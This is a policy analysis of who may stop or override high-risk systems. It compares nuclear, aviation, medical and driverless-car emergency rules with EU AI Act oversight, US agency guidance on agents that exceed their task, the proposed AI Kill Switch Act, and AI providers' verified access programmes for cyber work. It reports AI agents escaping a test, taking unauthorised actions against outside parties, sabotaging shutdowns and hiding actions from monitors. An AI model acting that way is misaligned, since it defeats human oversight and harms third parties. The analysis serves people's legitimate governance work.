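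Pilots have a broader emergency power than nuclear crews. Under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in charge of an aircraft is the final authority on its operation and, in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, may deviate from "any rule of this part" as far as the emergency requires. That part is Part 91, which contains general operating and flight rules, such as those on minimum heights and right of way. The power does not extend to the requirement to have a pilot's certificate, which is in Part 61.

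*Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter in the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, describes an even narrower power. The pilot may deviate from two subparts of Part 91, the general rules and the flight rules. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

Nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand, because a pilot flying alone has nobody to ask and even a crew may have only seconds. This is the clearest difference from the nuclear rule. Review is also light, since the pilot must send the FAA a written report only if it asks for one.

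A separate rule for scheduled airlines, section 121.557, gives captains more freedom. They may deviate from operating procedures, weather limits and the whole chapter of FAA regulations, including the rules on who may handle the controls, as far as safety requires. A captain could therefore accept help from somebody who would normally have to stay in the cabin, as the captain of United Airlines Flight 232 did in 1989 with an off-duty instructor from his airline. The rule requires a written report after every deviation.

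These powers belong to the pilot in command and, under the airline rule, also to the dispatcher on the ground. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, section 91.3 does not give a passenger who takes the controls permission to deviate from the rules, though the FAA seems very unlikely to punish someone for trying to survive.

*Emergency autoland* is another way to help this passenger. The avionics company Garmin developed it, and the FAA first certified it on a small aircraft in 2020. Anyone on board may start it by pressing a button. The system then chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control, flies to the airport, lands, and stops the engine. It can also start by itself if the pilot appears to be incapacitated.

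The button brings an aircraft to a safe state, as a simple stop function does for a machine on the ground. Switching off an aircraft in flight could kill everyone on board, so the designers automated all the steps needed to reach safety. The passenger needs no flying skill and only has to judge that the pilot cannot fly. If the passenger is wrong, the pilot can switch the system off. An AI developer could similarly build a command that switches pumps or patients' equipment to a tested backup before halting the agent, so that an untrained person doesn't have to work out the order of the steps.

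The first real use of autoland was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed near Denver. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin had lost pressure, the pilots had put on oxygen masks, and the system had engaged automatically. The pilots chose to leave it on. The case is evidence that the automation can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that a frightened, untrained passenger would press the button in time, because the system started itself and two certified pilots were there to overrule it.

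### Treating strangers and crossing state lines

Medicine has gone furthest in dropping the need for a licence, at least outside hospitals. All American states have some form of *Good Samaritan law*, which protects people from lawsuits over emergency help they give. California's covers anyone who helps in good faith and without pay at the scene of an emergency, unless their conduct amounts to gross negligence or worse. It therefore protects a passing engineer who tries to stop severe bleeding and does it badly.

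California gives people who provide medical help in an emergency both protection from lawsuits and permission to act. Its medical licensing law expressly does not prohibit service in an emergency. In this narrow setting, the state relaxes the licensing requirement without anyone checking beforehand.

California's Good Samaritan law excludes emergency departments and other places that usually offer medical care, so an engineer who helps at a roadside could not claim the same protection in an operating theatre. At the roadside there is often nobody with a medical licence, and an injured person may die before someone qualified arrives. A hospital can keep qualified staff on duty, and an amateur can do much more damage with its equipment.

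Aircraft cabins are an intermediate case, because an airline usually has no doctor on board and must rely on whoever answers the call for help. The Aviation Medical Assistance Act of 1998, a US federal law, protects the volunteer from lawsuits except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also protects the airline if it believed in good faith that the volunteer was medically qualified. This second protection is unusual and useful, because the person who controls access often has as much to fear from a lawsuit as the expert. A shift manager at the waterworks might turn the chemist away only because the utility would be liable if she were a fraud. But the same protection would give the manager less reason to check her credentials, so it would suit functions where a false expert can do limited harm.

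Most other medical emergency rules change only where a licence is valid. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined, a state in a declared emergency can ask other states for help. If they send someone with a professional licence, the requesting state treats that person as licensed there too, subject to any limits its governor sets. Courts can still hold helpers liable for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

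The compact covers professional and mechanical skills in general, so it could help a waterworks as well as a hospital. If a flood left the utility without staff, another state could send a licensed water engineer to work there. The compact would not help the chemist, because she has no water operator's licence. It would also do little for an engineer whose only credential for the dosing agent was its manufacturer's training course, since it recognises licences and certificates issued by a state. Nor would it cover AI companies' own lists of approved users, so a government that wanted them to be valid elsewhere would have to write a new rule.

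Many medical volunteers come forward on their own instead of through a state government, and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 some of them waited because it was unclear whether they could legally work. In response, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, produced the Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act in 2006, which fewer than half of the states have enacted. The act allows a practitioner who is licensed and in good standing in one state to work in another during a declared emergency after joining a registration system. Volunteers can register before or during the emergency, but the system must be able to confirm their licences before they treat anyone.

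Under the act, volunteers may not provide a service that their own licence does not allow, even if their counterparts in the state they are visiting could provide it. They must also respect that state's limits. When a licensing board decides on a penalty, it must take account of the pressure of the emergency and the volunteer's training. Some states went further in the pandemic and waived parts of their licensing rules, but the results have to be found in records rather than in the legal texts.

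Hospitals have instead relaxed the order of the checks, letting volunteer doctors start work before their licences are verified. For years the Joint Commission, which accredits most large American hospitals, allowed this when a hospital had activated its emergency plan and could not meet its patients' needs. The volunteer had to show official photo identification and one further piece of evidence, such as a licence or confirmation from a staff doctor who knew the volunteer's abilities. The hospital then had to supervise the volunteer and, if possible, check the licence with its issuer within 72 hours.

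This hospital rule for volunteers is one of the closest precedents for an emergency override. The hospital checks a volunteer's identity first and verifies the credential later, while a colleague watches the work. The volunteer still needs a licence from somewhere. The rule also suits treatment better than the release of secrets, because a hospital that discovers an impostor on the second day can dismiss them and examine their patients, while an AI provider cannot take back a dangerous capability that an impostor has used for two days.

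### Do emergencies relax procedure more than credentials?

The table compares the rules. "Place" means where a licence is valid.

| Rule | Who may act | What gives way | Who approves | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, Part 50 | The plant's licensed crew | Procedure: licence conditions and technical specifications | A senior operator or, in the NRC's 2008 draft reading, a superior | Immediate notice to the NRC, which considers whether the action was reasonable |
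| Nuclear, Part 53, self-reliant plant | Operators trained and examined by the company | Procedure, as in Part 50 | A generally licensed operator | The NRC can suspend an operator's licence |
| Flight under section 91.3 | The pilot in command | Procedure: rules in Part 91 | Nobody | Written report if the FAA asks |
| Scheduled airline flight | The captain or dispatcher | Procedure, and by its wording the rules on who handles the controls | Nobody | Written report every time |
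| Emergency autoland | Anyone on board | The need for a pilot at the controls | Nobody on the day; the FAA certifies the design | None specific to the button |
| Roadside care in California | Anyone | The need for a licence | Nobody | A court, if somebody alleges gross negligence or worse |
| Emergency Management Assistance Compact | Licence holders sent by another state | Place | The state asking for help | A court, for gross negligence or worse |
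| Uniform volunteer act | Registered practitioners licensed elsewhere | Place | The host state, through registration | Licensing boards, which consider the circumstances |
| Hospital disaster privileges | Licensed volunteers | The order of the checks | The hospital | Licence check within 72 hours |

The claim holds for the people who control reactors and aircraft. Emergency rules let them break many operating requirements, but someone with a licence, or a superior in the same organisation, still makes the decision. The airline rule and the literal reading of section 50.54 might let an outsider operate the controls, but only if an insider chooses to accept the help. Doctors and nurses in the two volunteer schemes also still need their credentials, which the schemes make valid in more places.

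Roadside care and autoland are exceptions. California requires no credential of a bystander who gives emergency care, and an autoland passenger needs none because the system lands the aircraft. It is more useful to ask why the exceptions occur where they do than to count them, since these are American rules from only three fields and another selection could change the proportions.

Staffing partly explains why emergency rules differ between these fields. The NRC can require a company to keep a licensed operator at the controls, and the FAA can require an airline to carry two pilots, but no state can put a doctor beside every road. Regulators insist on a credential in emergencies mostly where they also require someone who holds it to be present. Nuclear and airline rules are therefore a poor guide to what should happen when no certified operator is present, because regulators worked hard to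 prevent that situation. If an AI company copied the nuclear restriction without the staffing rule, it would bar uncertified people from using restricted functions without ensuring that a certified operator was available.

The other part of the explanation is how much harm a mistake can do. A bystander's mistake can hurt one person, who may well have died without help, while a visitor's mistake in a nuclear control room can endanger a region. If this explanation is right, we would expect regulators to drop the credential requirement when the design limits what an error can do, and Part 53 and autoland both fit. The two explanations are hard to separate, because regulators also require constant staffing in the places where errors can do great harm.

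These rules suggest different answers for the waterworks. It resembles a roadside emergency because the utility has no engineer on site at night, but it also resembles a reactor because a bad dose could reach thousands of homes. Under the rules, the utility could either add staff or provide a stop function that an untrained person can use safely. None of the rules lets an unlicensed expert take over a complex plant on her own judgement.

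Good Samaritan laws work by removing the fear of a lawsuit, since nothing physically prevents a bystander from helping. A similar legal exception for restricted AI functions would have no effect on its own, because the model's filters would still block the analyst. Someone at the provider would have to unlock the function, or the provider would have to build an override in advance.

### From the text to the control room

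None of these texts can show what people do in an emergency. A company may forbid its staff to use a power that the regulator has given them, and a crew under pressure may forget they have it. People also act without legal authority, because they often help first and consider the law later.

In 2004 the NRC approved a model security plan from the industry's trade association that required the most senior official present to get a licensed senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. The nuclear rule had never required this, according to the NRC's 2008 notice, but companies could keep the stricter arrangement. Some people in the industry were unsure what the rule meant more than twenty years after it took effect, and a crew with minutes to act would have had no time to settle the question.

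Even counting how often people use these powers is difficult. Under section 91.3, a pilot who breaks a flight rule to avoid a crash does not have to report it unless the FAA asks.

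## AI law and official guidance on who may intervene

Most AI law lists what a system must allow people to do and leaves the company to choose those people. Nuclear and aviation regulators instead name a post, such as the senior operator or the pilot in command, and list what its holder may do in an emergency. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

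### Competence without a licence in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. Besides the stop button, the provider must build in ways for human overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. It must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

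Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Skill and authority are therefore separate requirements in the Act, though a credential usually combines them.

The Act does not create a licence for overseers. It sets no examination or minimum hours of training, and no public body has to approve the person chosen, whereas reactor operators need the NRC's approval. The deployer decides for itself who is suitable, and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the rule. Providers can partly fill the gap, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which may specify the training an overseer needs. AI companies similarly set their own conditions for access to sensitive capabilities. A provider's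 course could then become a condition of lawful use, even though the Act itself does not prescribe one.

Suppose the dosing agent at the waterworks falls under the Act as a safety component in the supply of water. On the night of the emergency, the utility's manager could give the chemist authority by assigning her oversight by telephone. She already has much of the competence, but training is a problem because she has never used the agent. The Act does not define how much training is "necessary", so a lawyer could argue that stopping the agent takes very little, while changing its doses takes a lot. That would be a sensible reading, but Article 14 gives the power to interrupt the system to the same overseers who interpret and reverse its output. The utility may let more people stop the agent, but the Act does not require it to.

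Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act again does not specify who may order the suspension or, as Perez points out, on what conditions use may resume. The duty falls on the organisation, which is little help during a night shift if nobody present knows whether the decision is theirs.

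Article 14(5) sets the Act's strictest staffing rule. It covers remote biometric identification, which is software that recognises people at a distance, for example from their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In an emergency, D_c becomes the time until the second qualified person arrives. The second check also adds less safety than it appears to, because both people examine the same blurred image and may make the same mistake.

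EU or national law may drop this two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities where that law treats the check as disproportionate. The authorities most likely to need to act quickly may therefore be exempt. For everyone else, the Act's introductory text suggests that automatic logs of the two confirmations could be enough, to avoid needless delay.

Deployers do not yet have to comply with most of this. Legislators have postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and water supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. How strictly authorities will interpret "necessary competence" will remain unclear until the duties apply.

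### Police who start before a judge agrees

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, such as scanning the faces in a station crowd, except for certain purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law that permits such use, and a judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand.

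In a duly justified urgent situation, police may start without this authorisation. They must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs.

Article 5's urgency rule is an emergency override in most respects, but it postpones only the judge's decision. The permitted purposes stay the same, and the police still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Urgency also doesn't widen the group of people who may use the system, so Article 5 doesn't authorise a university expert in face recognition to use it, even if the police badly need one.

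Deletion is meant to take away whatever the police gained by claiming an emergency that did not exist. It can remove files, but it can't undo a search of somebody's flat or erase an officer's memory of a face. Article 5 also limits the time for requesting authorisation to 24 hours but sets no deadline for the answer, so an unauthorised use could run for longer than a day if the judge is slow.

Article 46 makes a similar exception for the system itself. A provider must normally put a high-risk system through an assessment before anyone uses it. When there is an imminent threat to life, police or civil protection authorities may start using an unassessed system and request permission during or after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop and discard the results. The requirement in Article 26(2) for competent overseers has no emergency exception, so it still applies when authorities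 use an unassessed system.

### American guidance on agents that exceed their task

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

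NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) centres on the "SI control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. The definition excludes the actions of an agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden commands, because the agencies count those actions as instructed.

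Under the first practice, companies should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly, and write a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and enforces them automatically. The second includes severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the sixth as calling for automatic shutdown of affected runs and a pause for similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policies should cover outages of the monitoring software and tampering with it. A failed monitor is a useful trigger because people can observe it without first agreeing on how dangerous the agent is.

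National Law Review covers all ten practices and mentions no rule on who may order a shutdown. But according to The Vanguard USA, companies should start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Under the seventh practice, they should first test that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also record the remaining risk.

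The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. Leaving the stop to software is riskier in deployment than in a laboratory, because an automatic shutdown could interrupt a process that can't easily be brought to a safe state. Software also stops only what people foresaw when they wrote its policy. When something new happens, a person has to decide, and each company must choose who. OpenAI gave that power to its on-call staff in August.

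Outsiders can report an incident under the second practice but have no say in ending it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies overlooked the organisations that agents break into. According to the article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such worries, but the delay does hinder outside help, because a victim can't ask the developer to halt an agent without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face had authority over its own servers, so it was able to stop the July attack without knowing where it came from.

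CISA went further on personnel in an alert of 30 November about attackers who use AI agents to automate break-ins. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) reports numerous such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The agency urged organisations to designate people with authority to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes this as "advance authorization".

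The reason is speed. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. MeriTalk cites research by Elastic, another security company, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If much of Roth's hour is spent finding someone who is allowed to decide, naming that person beforehand will save more time than a faster alarm. Both companies sell defensive products and have reason to stress the danger, but a committee cannot meet in time to stop a break-in that takes minutes.

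NIST may yet say more about responsibilities. MeriTalk reported that more than 400 people took part in a workshop on NIST's incident guidance, and that participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on AI malfunctions and misuse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the Director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company's own staff would carry out the order.

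Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the power would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. The computing used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. A utility that only uses an AI agent would not be covered, but it would lose the agent if the government shut down the model behind it.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers large-scale harm, sabotaged shutdowns, a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". In that scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Most of these triggers do not require casualties,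 so the government could act before anyone was hurt, but a credible warning of an imminent incident would not be enough for an order.

The definition excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming", meaning simulated attacks to find a system's flaws, or other structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test, so the exclusion might cover it. A government lawyer could argue that it does not, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. The bill does not define "other structured testing", however, so the company's lawyer could argue that the attack falls under that term.

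The company would have to obey the order while disputing this. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not require the Secretary to consult the company's engineers or any outside expert, and a cabinet secretary may know too little about the system. The NRC had the same worry about letting its own staff approve emergency departures at nuclear plants. However, the company would keep its own power to stop the system, so the Secretary would be an additional decision-maker. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, which are evidence that a hasty stop might destroy. The bill has no provision on when the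 company may switch the system back on.

The government has already stopped AI models without such a law. In June it used an unpublished export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic restored worldwide access on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Lieu's bill would provide part of what Anthropic asked for by including a published trigger and a right of appeal.

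Congress had not passed the ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill by the autumn. Lieu said on 6 August that it had to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI. The bill lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Firefighters and driverless cars

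California's rules on what an outsider may order are more detailed than those in any of these documents, but they cover only driverless cars. The state legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, and the law's main duties took effect on 1 July 2026. A company that operates driverless cars must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a police officer or firefighter beside it speak to remote staff.

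An emergency official may also send the company a geofencing message that marks an area, such as the streets around a fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, since there is no driver to fine.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles added its own regulations in 2026. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, so that a firefighter can move a car that is in the way.

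These officials need no credential for the car. Their standing in another profession is enough, and the law limits them to a few orders that fit what they know. A fire captain can judge which streets must be clear, and the company's staff work out how to clear them. Under the same arrangement, the chemist at the waterworks could order the dosing to stop, and someone at the agent's manufacturer would carry out the order remotely. The override goes further because the firefighter takes over the car. It is still a modest step, since almost every firefighter can drive and moving a car a few metres is much easier than running a fleet.

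Under California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars, a remote operator must hold the class of driving licence needed for the vehicle. The company must also train its remote operators on the particular system and certify that they have completed the training.

Emergency crews wanted more power because of what happened in San Francisco, where driverless taxis spread earliest in California. By August 2023, the city's fire department had counted 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, for instance by stopping in front of fire engines. Many of the cars had stood still because their software could not handle a situation, a response their designers considered safe. The crews needed somebody to move these cars, so a stop button would not have helped.

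An accident on 2 October 2023 had the opposite problem. A car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so it pulled over towards the kerb, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Anyone on the pavement could have seen that the taxi had to stay put. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

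A power cut on 20 December 2025 tested remote staff instead. Traffic lights failed across much of San Francisco, and taxis run by Waymo, another driverless car company, stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. It had trained people to answer these requests, but said the power cut caused so many at once that the answers came late. All three episodes predate the July 2026 rules. The blackout in particular gives reason to doubt that a company could answer every crew within 30 seconds in an emergency that led most of them to call.

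### Should more people be able to stop a system than run it?

California separates the right to order a machine out of the way from the right to operate it. Supporters of extending this separation to AI in general can argue that recognising danger takes different knowledge from operating a system. A chemist who knows what too much chlorine does to people can see that a dosing agent must stop, even if she doesn't know how it chooses a dose. A company that loses money during every shutdown also has a reason to delay, so it helps if someone without that interest can act.

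Perez offers some evidence that missing authority is a problem. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason depended on the kind of harm. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, the reason was usually a lack of technical means.

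This supports the argument for the first group only. The waterworks belongs to the second group, and giving the chemist authority to stop an agent achieves little if the agent has no working stop. The 80 percent figure also warrants some caution, because language models did the coding and the database probably contains too few successful stops. A system that somebody stops within seconds may never cause an incident worth reporting.

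The objection to giving many people the power to stop a system is that it invites mistakes and sabotage. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that anyone could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they did this to cars that were operating normally. Even the simplest stop can hurt people. Perez notes that halting an escalator unnecessarily may injure riders. An official emergency line also attracts impostors. Companies must answer within 30 seconds and clear an area within two minutes, which leaves little time to verify that the caller is a fire captain.

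The harm from a mistaken order depends on how much it stops. A false geofencing message empties a few streets of taxis, while a mistaken order against a large model cuts off every hospital, business and security team that relies on it. California can therefore reasonably let any emergency official send the message, and Lieu's bill can reasonably reserve the order for one cabinet secretary. Similarly, a company could let anyone on duty halt a single agent but let only a senior person withdraw the model from all customers. When many people have the authority to act, each may expect somebody else to use it, so the company would still have to name one person who must act.

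The rules for restarting a system also affect who should be allowed to stop it. The American agencies' practices call for tests, a written record and senior leadership's approval before an agent runs again. These precautions are sound after a genuine incident, but they also let a prankster who stops a system in one second keep it out of use for days. A company that gives many people a stop button therefore needs a quick way to confirm that a stop was a false alarm.

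## How AI companies verify users of restricted cyber functions

None of the laws described so far specifies a credential for using an AI model to reverse-engineer malicious code. The security analyst who wants to help the waterworks therefore depends on the model's provider for access. Anthropic and OpenAI block many such requests from the public, and each runs a verified access programme for defenders. Both programmes began in 2026, and the companies have changed the rules often since.

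### Why defence and attack look alike to a filter

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The sender might be a programmer who wants to fix a program before anyone attacks it, or a thief who has copied someone else's program. A correct answer would list the same flaws in either case, and nothing in the request shows whose code it is or what the sender will do next.

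Investigating a break-in is even harder for a filter to recognise, because the attacker created much of the evidence. Van de Meer (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. An analyst could therefore ask a harmless question and still set off the filter by attaching the file she wants explained. Van de Meer, an IT administrator, wrote his account after a filter cut off an answer while he was working in September and a weaker model took over.

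A provider can switch off its automatic filters for a single account, but refusals learned in training are part of the model, so a user who needs them removed usually has to use a different model.

Some security work remains open to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) quotes the company as saying that anyone can still use those models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts.

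A verified access programme relies on facts the request doesn't contain, such as who is asking, who employs them and whose systems they are allowed to examine. The provider assumes that someone who has shown a passport, explained their work and agreed to monitoring is unlikely to be an attacker. Because the provider is judging the person, it will sometimes be wrong about what they do with a particular answer.

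### Anthropic's three tiers

The table shows the tiers on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December 2026. A red team carries out simulated attacks with permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks and building tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
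| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target review time because Anthropic examines each applicant in depth with the US government. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that this top tier will include the members of Project Glasswing, the organisations that had been using Anthropic's strongest cyber models since April. The water utility would normally belong in Defense Access, since running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for a higher tier.

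Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work and accept the terms, but they take no examination. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login. These login rules guard against the kind of account theft that criminals have used to fake emergency data requests.

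Professional certificates count only as evidence for Red Team Access, and are often optional. Anthropic accepts OSCP and GPEN, two qualifications for people who carry out test attacks, and tester registration with CREST, an industry body. A company's in-house red team can offer one of these certificates, public evidence of its work, or a redacted internal test report. The company must also document its wider security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Government red teams have the same three choices but don't have to document a wider programme.

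An established testing firm can qualify without showing any individual's certificate, for example through an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Only smaller firms without such proof must have certified testers. They need at least two, along with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

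Of the four things a credential may attest, Anthropic checks identity in every tier and asks for evidence of skill mainly when the work involves attacking systems. This is reasonable for diagnosis, where a dishonest analyst is usually more dangerous than an unskilled one. But it makes Defense Access little evidence of its holder's skill. A shift manager who learned that a visiting analyst had it would know that Anthropic had checked her identity, but would still have to judge her ability.

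Anthropic holds users accountable mainly by keeping data. Everyone in the programme must let it retain records of their use so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. A hospital might hesitate to upload logs that contain patients' details. Anthropic plans a service that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and safeguards in other fields, such as biology, still apply in every tier. If attackers tampered with a water supply, a microbiologist on the utility's approved team could get help with malicious code but would face the ordinary restrictions on questions about a pathogen. Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

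Seat limits could cut off an organisation's access in a crisis if it adds people in a hurry. On Claude Console, the service for organisations that build on Anthropic's models, every administrator takes up a seat. If an organisation exceeds its limit for Red Team (75 seats) or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, while Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI's help page listed these models at the end of November 2026:

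| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
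| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender who has only Blue therefore gets relaxed safeguards on older models, but the same safeguards as the general public on the newest general models. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, it said both were open to approved individuals, but according to the help page, Red is now limited to organisations, with a few exceptions.

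After OpenAI approves a company, the approval has no effect until an administrator of the company's workspace enables Daybreak for chosen users or groups, or for a particular project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn on a separate switch, which is off by default. These steps are sensible on a normal day because they keep relaxed safeguards away from people who don't need them. But in an emergency at two in the morning, an approved company could still get refusals because its only administrator is asleep. Anthropic's business customers have the same problem, because their administrators must also assign access after approval.

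OpenAI has started to restrict what its cyber model does as well as who may use it. It launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, trained it to stay within the scope researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Checks like these would help in an emergency override because they would limit what an impostor could do after getting in.

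### What the companies' own tests measure

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of the difference between OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, bypassing a login and gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with the Red tier, completed 95.0 percent of the requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0 percent under the Blue tier and 1.5 percent with standard safeguards. An earlier cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent.

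Blue raised the rate by only half a percentage point, but the test is a poor measure of its value because the requests were advanced and mostly offensive, and Blue is meant for other work. The test doesn't measure how often the model helps with routine incident response. It is also internal and measures whether a model is willing to answer, so a wrong answer could count as a completed request.

OpenAI states that Blue removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model still refused 98 percent of these requests, which suggests that its training accounts for nearly all of those refusals. An emergency override that only switched off the filters would therefore do little for an expert who needed this kind of help, and she would also need access to another model.

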